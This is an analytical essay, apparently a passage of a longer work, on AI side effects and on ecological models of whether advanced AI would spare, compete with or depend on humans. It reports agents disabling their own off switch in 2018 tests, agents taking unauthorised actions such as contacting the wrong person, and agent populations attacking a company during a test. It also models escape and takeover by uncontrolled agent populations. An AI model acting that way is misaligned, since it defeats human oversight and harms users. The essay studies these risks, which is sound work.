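A low-impact goal does little to determine the end-state, because the agent leaves the world on its existing course. A low-impact assistant at a coal company would let the company's emissions continue. It is also doubtful that the goal would last, since customers may prefer an agent that does more. One of the 2018 tests gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. With an inaction baseline, agents using versions of relative reachability that penalised only losses of ability often disabled the switch, because an agent that keeps running can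 reach more states.

Work on today's language-model agents has largely moved from penalties to tests and permissions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests in which a language model imitates real tools, so that researchers can see risky actions without the consequences. It also describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions. A common standard for connecting models to tools lets suppliers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. The paper reports attempts to train small models to avoid side effects. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was ambiguous.

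*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often AI agents do damage. It tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. Among the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% still contained an unauthorised change, which a test of success alone would have missed.

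The baseline here is whatever the user permitted. This is much easier to check than a world in which the agent never acted, but it protects less, because an agent that deleted the only records of a rare orchid at its user's request would still get a perfect score.

### AI that keeps humans as people keep pandas

Neither approach explains why a superintelligence that had escaped human control would spare anyone. Some people hope, not unreasonably, that it would conserve humans of its own accord. As societies grew richer, they spent more on protecting wild animals that gave them nothing in return. A superintelligence could protect people with far less effort than people need to protect tigers. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost none of the available sunlight, and even a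 weak preference for conservation might be enough to make it do so.

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that an AI would have a reason to preserve human civilisation even if it didn't care about people. Any AI benefits from learning more about the world, and the essay claims that it can't learn anything really new from its own simulations. Human civilisation is the richest known source of patterns that the AI did not make itself, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would keep it, in case something there helped against a rival. The AI would also interfere as little as possible to avoid contaminating its data, which the essay compares to sterilising space probes before they land on Mars.

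A commenter asked why free and happy humans would be the best source of novelty when an AI could breed stranger creatures, force people to invent things, or design a chaotic machine. The author answered that the AI would learn less from patterns it had shaped. That is a reasonable argument against forcing people to invent things, but it would also keep the AI from curing a plague, since a cure would shape human lives too. Nor does it explain why the AI would need eight billion people, or why it would still need them once it had little left to learn.

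In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that AI will want to conserve humans as people conserve nature. Their main reason is that they expect AI to end up with strange desires, and the wish to conserve nature is one of many odd human traits that it probably won't share. They also argue that a similar wish would not save people. Humans protect pandas but let the giant earwig die out, and many would gladly be rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Given the technology, people might well change screwworm flies, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, so that they caused less pain. An AI might similarly keep humans but remove loneliness or music because it conflicted with the AI's other values.

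The evidence that conservation is selective is a little one-sided, because laws can also protect species that hardly anyone loves. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save the snail darter, a small fish. But Congress exempted the dam the following year, so the example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about whether such protection lasts.

### If the AI cared about humans in particular

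The selectivity of conservation matters less if the AI cares about humans in particular, since they would then be a favoured species, as pandas are now. Whether humans would remain unaltered depends on what the AI valued about them.

An AI that valued the human species could be content with the guarded island described earlier. Wildlife managers devoted to a species still fence in its members, choose their mates and cull them when there are too many, so valuing a species rules out only its extinction.

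The screwworm argument would be stronger if the AI valued human happiness, because someone who cares about an animal has more reason to change whatever makes it suffer. People, for example, are much fonder of dogs than of earwigs and have altered dogs far more.

The reply fails only if the AI also cares about what people choose for themselves, including whether they want to be changed. Such an AI would not try to relieve people's loneliness until they asked for help. Conservationists don't ask pandas for consent before putting them in a breeding programme, so this AI would no longer resemble a conservationist. It would have a human-centred objective, with the usual problems of whose choices count and how the AI might influence them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that, for people to flourish, developers will probably have to make an AI that cares specifically about human flourishing,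 and that this will not happen without deliberate effort. The comparison with conservation does not show how to make such an AI.

### Values that AI systems would keep for their own reasons

Some people doubt that any goal humans chose would last among superintelligent systems that kept redesigning themselves and one another. They therefore look for values that such systems would keep for their own reasons, and survival is the obvious candidate. New physics might give these systems weapons or experiments powerful enough to destroy all of them, along with everything else, much as nuclear weapons threaten people now. To survive, they would need to cooperate, judge which experiments were too risky, and ensure that their successors remained careful. Because the community would depend on these habits, it would have a motive to preserve them through each redesign.

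This is a good argument for durability, but it doesn't tie the values to human survival. A community of AI systems could manage its own risks on a planet without people. It might regard people as one of those risks, since they could start a war or build a rival system.

Supporters argue that self-interest could lead AI systems to protect humans. Suppose some of the systems are sentient (they have experiences) and want to go on existing. Each might worry that the others would someday disregard its interests. Its safest option would be a rule protecting all sentient beings, including humans, because a rule that protected only some could later be narrowed further. Supporters admit that nobody knows whether such systems would be sentient, and that the argument doesn't cover the period before a community of such systems exists.

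Even if advanced AI systems were sentient, a rule protecting only them might suit them better than one protecting all sentient beings. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of losing everything, which it values at 100, and that the broader rule would halve the risk. That rule is worth 5 to the system, so it would give up 2 to share resources with humans. But if the narrower rule also halved the risk and required the system to give up nothing, the system would choose that one. Humans would be safe only if excluding them made the AI systems noticeably less secure, perhaps because a community that abandoned its weakest members could not be trusted to protect the rest.

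People have faced a similar choice. They are sentient, have often seen majorities exclude minorities, and have gradually come to count the interests of more humans. They still slaughter chickens by the billion, and few seem to worry that this puts their own rights at risk.

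## Where comparisons between ecosystems and AI systems hold and where they fail

Some people hope that AI might preserve humans as humans preserve pandas. This compares humans and AI to species that share a habitat. Ecologists have equations for how such species interact, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI. How much anyone can conclude from the comparison depends on whether it is a metaphor, a shared mathematical model or a prediction.

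### Metaphors, models and predictions

Technology companies use "ecosystem" as a metaphor. Google applies the word to everything connected to its Android operating system, and Singapore's stock exchange has advertised itself as a "trusted ecosystem". In *Your platform is not an ecosystem*, Maria (2022) objects that a single owner designs and controls such a platform for particular results, whereas nobody runs a real ecosystem. She prefers to call it a plantation. The choice of word matters because people may trust an ecosystem to balance itself, but they expect a plantation's owner to take responsibility for its run-off. A metaphor can't establish which of the two a company resembles, so somebody has to find out who controls what.

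Two things can share a mathematical model even if they have little else in common. The Lotka–Volterra equations, devised for interacting species, also describe rival technologies and businesses, as *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) notes. *Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)* uses them in a method for estimating a robot's location, although the robot's guesses are not living things.

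Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* that AI systems and their surroundings, like insect colonies, cities and financial markets, have feedback loops, sudden changes at thresholds, and small failures that cascade. For example, a flaw in one widely used model can turn up in every product that depends on it.

Prediction also requires measuring the quantities in the model and testing the result against events. The features that Kolt and colleagues describe make systems difficult to forecast. Even simulated ecosystems can be unpredictable. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022), runs that differed only in their random numbers ranged from extinction within one season to coexistence for more than a million generations. A good fit also does not prove that a model has the causes right. *Tuning Agent-Based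 Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2026) adjusted a simulation of individual predators and prey until its population curves resembled the classic Lotka-Volterra curves, but warns that one cannot infer a unique set of behaviours from such curves.

### Two populations in competition

Red and grey squirrels in Britain live in the same woods and rely on the same resources. In the competitive Lotka–Volterra model, each population grows more slowly as it approaches its carrying capacity, the number that its surroundings can support, and the other population uses up part of that capacity. For H units of humans and A units of AI, with carrying capacities of 100 and 150, the equations are

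dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + aA)/100)

dA/dt = r_A A (1 − (A + bH)/150).

Here r_H and r_A are the growth rates of small human and AI populations with no competitors. The number a is the effect on humans of one more unit of AI, relative to one more unit of humans. If a is 1, an extra unit of AI uses as much of what people need as an extra unit of people would. The number b is the effect of humans on AI, which is 0.5 in this example. All the figures are illustrative.

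Suppose a is 1. A few AI systems introduced into a world of 100 humans can increase in number, because the humans take up only 0.5 × 100 = 50 of AI's capacity of 150. A few humans introduced into a world of 150 units of AI can't, because the AI more than fills the human capacity of 100. Humans therefore die out, and AI settles at 150.

If a is 0.5, the same 150 units of AI take up only 75 of the human capacity, so a small human population can grow. Both populations stop changing when H + 0.5A = 100 and A + 0.5H = 150, which gives about 33 for humans and 133 for AI.

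| Effect of AI on humans (a) | Humans settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 143 |
| 0.67 or more | 0 | 150 |

*Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* gives the usual rule of thumb that two species can coexist when each competes more strongly with its own kind than with the other. This isn't enough when the capacities are unequal. If a is 0.8, humans and AI each compete more strongly with their own kind, but humans still die out because 0.8 × 150 = 120, which exceeds 100. AI could also displace people without becoming more harmful per unit. With a at 0.5, humans would disappear once AI's capacity reached 200, which could happen if people built more power stations.

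The growth rates affect only how long this takes. If a is 1, AI is at 150 and r_H is 2% a year, the remaining human population declines by about 1% a year and halves in roughly 70 years.

The model tracks population size rather than welfare, so the 33 units of humans might be free and prosperous, or they might live like the people on the guarded island. The two populations also might not compete at all. If each helped the other, a and b would be negative, and with both at −0.5, humans would settle at about 233 and AI at about 267, far more than either could reach alone. Because the same equations can describe rivals or partners, researchers need other evidence to determine which people and AI will be.

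### A threshold for growth

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a different model to ask when a population of unauthorised AI agents would grow and when it would die out. The question became less hypothetical in July 2026, when hundreds of interacting OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on another company during a test. Their growth equation is

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ),

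where N is the number of agents and τ is the length of one round. In each round the agents succeed in adding members with probability p(N), and success brings in κ new agents for each existing one. A share μ of the agents drops out, for example because people shut them down. The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

If the agents worked separately, p would be the same for a population of any size, and growth would depend only on how capable each agent was. Crawley and Tanaka assume instead that agents pool their work and that larger groups succeed more often:

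p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

Here N₀ is the size of a tested group, p₀ is its success rate, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In the paper's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to grow, so it shrinks. If β is 0.035, the success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A population below that size dies out and a larger one grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

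Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The fish stock in the opening example had a similar threshold, below which a fixed catch wiped it out. Fishery managers try to keep a population above such a threshold, whereas AI developers would want to keep unauthorised agents below one.

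They would first have to know where it was, and in the model its location depends heavily on β. The table varies β and keeps everything else in the example the same.

| β | Fall in the chance of failure when the group doubles | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0175 | 1.2% | about 13,400 agents |
| 0.035 | 2.4% | about 463 agents |
| 0.07 | 4.7% | about 86 agents |

A small error in measuring the benefit of collaboration could therefore make the estimated threshold wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy and don't claim that any present population is near a threshold. They assume that agents can share work efficiently, never run short of computing power, and drop out at the same rate regardless of population size. The constant loss rate is doubtful, because defenders would probably notice a large population sooner. In the example, the success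 rate at 1,000 agents is only about 22%, so if κ is 1, a population of that size shrinks if it loses 25% of its members each round instead of 20%.

Crawley and Tanaka's practical advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They want developers to increase the size of a group of agents gradually, in controlled surroundings, and measure how its abilities change. A safe result with a small group is weak evidence about a large one, and developers now run very large groups. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem in 2026, but Crawley and Tanaka found that its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks went no higher than 16 agents.

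### The second-species argument

Neither model gives a reason to expect that AI will compete with people. The best-known biological reason is the second-species argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* begins with the claim that humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" surpassed them in those abilities, humans would lose control of the future, which would then lose most of its value. The argument also claims that AI will be that species. Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the fate of gorillas now depends on their more intelligent relatives, humans. Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts also quotes, considers the argument "very far from airtight" but likes the intuition that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

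AI Impacts also lists objections to the idea that greater intelligence leads to dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. Calculators are better at sums than any human but have no power over people. And humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store knowledge and pass it on.

The elephants show that intelligence alone isn't enough for dominance, but the argument concerns conflicts in which both sides want the same things, and elephants and moths rarely do. The point about culture is probably right about human history, but it offers little reassurance because AI systems learn from what people have written and can pass on what they learn by copying.

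In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the biology behind the comparison. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues say that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its climate or habitat. They argue that AI does none of these things, because people supply its energy and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and the people who build it decide how it affects the climate.

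This is a useful account of what would have to happen for AI to cause an extinction. But the Devonian plants are also a reason not to be complacent, since they did enormous damage without being clever or hostile. AI can also compete with people for resources even when other people supply it with those resources. If a data centre outbids a town for electricity, the town has less electricity, whoever owns the data centre. In the competition model, *a* can therefore be positive even if every AI system has a human owner.

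### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Richards and colleagues think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, is far more likely than competition. Other critics of the second-species argument add avoidance and indifference, and argue that these peaceful outcomes vastly outnumber exterminations in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves seem to catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers avoid jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and most people are indifferent to plankton.

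Examples of species coexisting are a poor guide to how likely advanced AI is to coexist with people. They leave out species that others have wiped out, and most pairs of living species hardly affect each other, whereas the worry about AI is that it might want land, energy and materials that people use. It could then harm people without being hostile to them, just as people who clear a rainforest usually have nothing against the beetles in it. A fairer sample would include only species whose habitat a more capable species wanted, and those have fared much worse.

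Supporters of the peaceful view reply that greater ability shouldn't change the odds of elimination, because it makes avoidance and cooperation easier too. That follows only if it makes all three easier to the same degree. Avoidance also means giving up whatever the other side is using, and greater ability can make that more valuable. Suppose an AI could get 10 units of what it wants from land where people live, but would use up 20 units seizing it. It does better to leave them alone. If new technology lets it get 100 units from the same land and seizing it still takes 20, the AI gains 80 by seizing it.

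### Dependence on human-run power and chips

The case for mutualism is stronger while AI can't maintain itself. People run the mines, power stations, chip factories and cables that AI needs. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would need people for this work, much as people need plants for oxygen. The competition model leaves out this dependence, giving AI a carrying capacity of 150 with or without humans. At present, AI's capacity without humans would soon be close to zero, so the model's ending in which humans vanish and AI thrives could not happen.

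In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models what happens as an AI becomes less dependent on people. People and the AI divide one unit of resources. Suppose the AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of the unit to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose also that this share is enough to keep human labour and institutions going. If the AI hands over the fifth, it keeps 80% of the resources and works at full productivity. If it cuts people off, it has all the resources but works at a fraction θ of full productivity. Both sides can therefore gain from a deal when θ is 0.5, but when θ is 0.9, an AI that doesn't care about people does better without them. Making the AI more capable doesn't change this comparison unless it also makes the AI less dependent on people.

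Mohseni also points out that a deal both sides accept need not be mutualism. Suppose people had a welfare score of 60 before AI and would fall to 20 if negotiations failed. They would accept a deal that left them at 35, and the peace might last, but they would be much worse off than before AI. People could hold out for more if they could do the AI serious harm. Otherwise they would have to rely on the AI caring about them.

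Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar result through natural selection. AI systems that share software and equipment can fail together, and if people restore the helpful ones first, being helpful works as insurance against such failures. Suppose such a failure occurs in 2% of AI generations (each being one cycle of training and release) and helping people uses 10% of a system's resources. If people always recognise which systems are helpful, and the systems can't restore themselves, selection favours lineages that help 20% of the time (0.02/0.10). Any capacity for self-repair lowers that share, which reaches zero once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

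In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems' complete dependence on people protects humanity from extinction. When human numbers fall, people can restore fewer AI systems, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) reaches a more optimistic result. In a simplified version of its equations, strengthening any reciprocal tie never lowers the level at which either side settles, and usually raises it. This is reassuring only if the ties stay reciprocal, and Mohseni, like Lo and Zhao, gives reasons to doubt that they will.

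AI is becoming more like a self-sustaining species, but unevenly. It does far more software work in 2026 than it did in the GPT-4 era, when Richards and colleagues wrote, but people still run nearly all of the physical supply chain. Robots would have to replace them for AI to sustain itself. Richards and colleagues regard each major step towards full automation as a checkpoint at which people can intervene. People can, but the companies deciding whether to take the next step may profit from it.

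### What counts as one AI system

Both population models use the number of AI systems, but it isn't obvious what to count. Crawley and Tanaka count active systems, treating a controller and its internal helpers as one. Lo and Zhao count units of computing power of a fixed size. If a company replaced 1,000 small agents with 100 large ones that each used ten times as much computing power, its AI population would fall by 90% by Crawley and Tanaka's definition and stay the same by Lo and Zhao's.

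The choice can change the conclusions as well as the totals. Lo and Zhao's insurance works because the systems in a lineage act independently, so some help people while others look after themselves. If they acted as one, a mixture would offer no protection, and selection would favour lineages that always helped or never did.

Biologists have similar trouble counting aspens, since a whole grove may be a single plant. Researchers can manage the problem by stating which unit they use and checking whether a different unit would reverse the result. The problem is probably permanent, however, because owners can merge or divide AI agents at will. This is true even of agents with their own memories and accounts, which look more like individuals than a bare model does.

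### Redesign and speed

Ecologists can often treat a and b as constants while populations rise and fall, because animals such as squirrels inherit their appetites, but developers can change how an AI system behaves with a single update. In the competition example, an update that raised a from 0.5 to 0.7 would turn coexistence into human extinction, and one that lowered it to 0.25 would more than double the number of humans. If such updates arrive every few months, nobody can use the equations to project the next century.

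Copying also removes a protection that ecosystems get from variety. A disease that kills one species of tree usually spares others, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. AI development is becoming less like ordinary descent, because developers increasingly use AI to help redesign its successors. Developers have much more control over what they produce than breeders of domesticated animals do.

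AI also changes much faster than the people who have to respond to it. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation. Speed alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, because bacteria reproduce even faster and humanity has survived them throughout its history. But the immune system can respond to a new infection within days or weeks, while legislatures may take years to respond to a new kind of AI.

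Speed can also decide the end-state, though it did not in the competition model. Lo and Zhao ran a simulation in which people could restore more AI systems as their own numbers grew. Two runs started identically and differed only in when the AI systems failed. In one, five failures during the first human generation held AI back long enough for the human population to grow and make helpfulness worthwhile, and both populations flourished. The other had only one failure, so AI grew too quickly and humans dwindled towards zero. Over 1,000 runs, humans outpaced AI within ten generations 52% of the time. Lo and Zhao don't present this as a real-world probability, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The difference in speed will probably persist, because developers can shorten a training cycle but nobody can do much to shorten a human generation.

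### No earlier state to return to

Conservationists can restore a wood to a past condition, even if they disagree about whether to choose its condition in 1750 or in 1900. The world's AI systems have never had a natural condition, so nobody can say what would count as damage to them. If half of all AI models disappeared next year, the Red List's formula for severity would be useless. The word "healthy" has no clear meaning for a population of AI systems unless somebody specifies what the systems should do and for whom.

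AI will not gain a natural baseline as time passes. Historians in 2100 will have records of AI in 2026, but those records will describe a technology in the middle of rapid change.

Human society does have an earlier state. Mohseni measures mutualism against how well off people were before AI, without claiming that this is the right standard for every purpose. This reference state is usable and human-centred, but it is becoming harder to observe. People who grow up with AI may regard whatever control they have over their lives as normal, just as young fisheries scientists regarded depleted fish stocks as normal. Researchers could guard against this by recording how people learn, work and make decisions without AI while enough people still do.

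### Foresight and bargaining

Maria remembers an early home-computer simulation in which foxes multiplied until they had eaten too many rabbits, declined, and multiplied again once the rabbits recovered. Foxes that understood this cycle might have agreed to eat less. People can understand such cycles, and AI systems increasingly can too, which undermines any model in which each side always responds to the other in the same way. Jedlička's point that people react to what they expect also applies here.

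Foresight can also make matters worse, because people, unlike squirrels, may start a war to prevent a later loss of power. Mohseni borrows a finding from the theory of war, that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger. Suppose people would have a 50% chance of winning a conflict with AI now and only 10% in five years. They might be happy to settle for half of the world's resources, but they would have little reason to believe they would keep that share, and some might prefer to fight at once.

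Mohseni also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that people and AI systems both gain from repeated trade. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems, which may neither need people nor have reason to fear them. As AI systems get better at planning, they become less like animals in this respect, and bargaining theory becomes a better guide to them than ecology.

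### Systems with a purpose

An ecosystem has no purpose, so researchers who want to simulate one may have to remove the objective built into their usual methods. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) takes a standard mathematical description of several agents in a shared world, deletes the reward function that would define their goals, and adds a record of which agents are alive and who their parents were. Commercial AI developers, by contrast, put great effort into choosing the rewards.

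Even if Clements had been right that ecosystems develop towards a stable climax community, AI development would have no counterpart to it, because somebody chose what each AI system is for. They can choose differently or answer for the consequences, so nobody can defend the results as a natural balance that people should leave alone.

A population of systems can lack a purpose even though each of its members has one. For example, several navigation apps can each pick the quickest route and together fill a quiet village with traffic. In this way, AI as a whole already resembles an ecosystem much more than any single product does.

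A single AI system differs from an ecosystem as long as somebody can change its goal or switch it off. This difference would gradually disappear among many AI systems if nobody controlled which ones multiplied.
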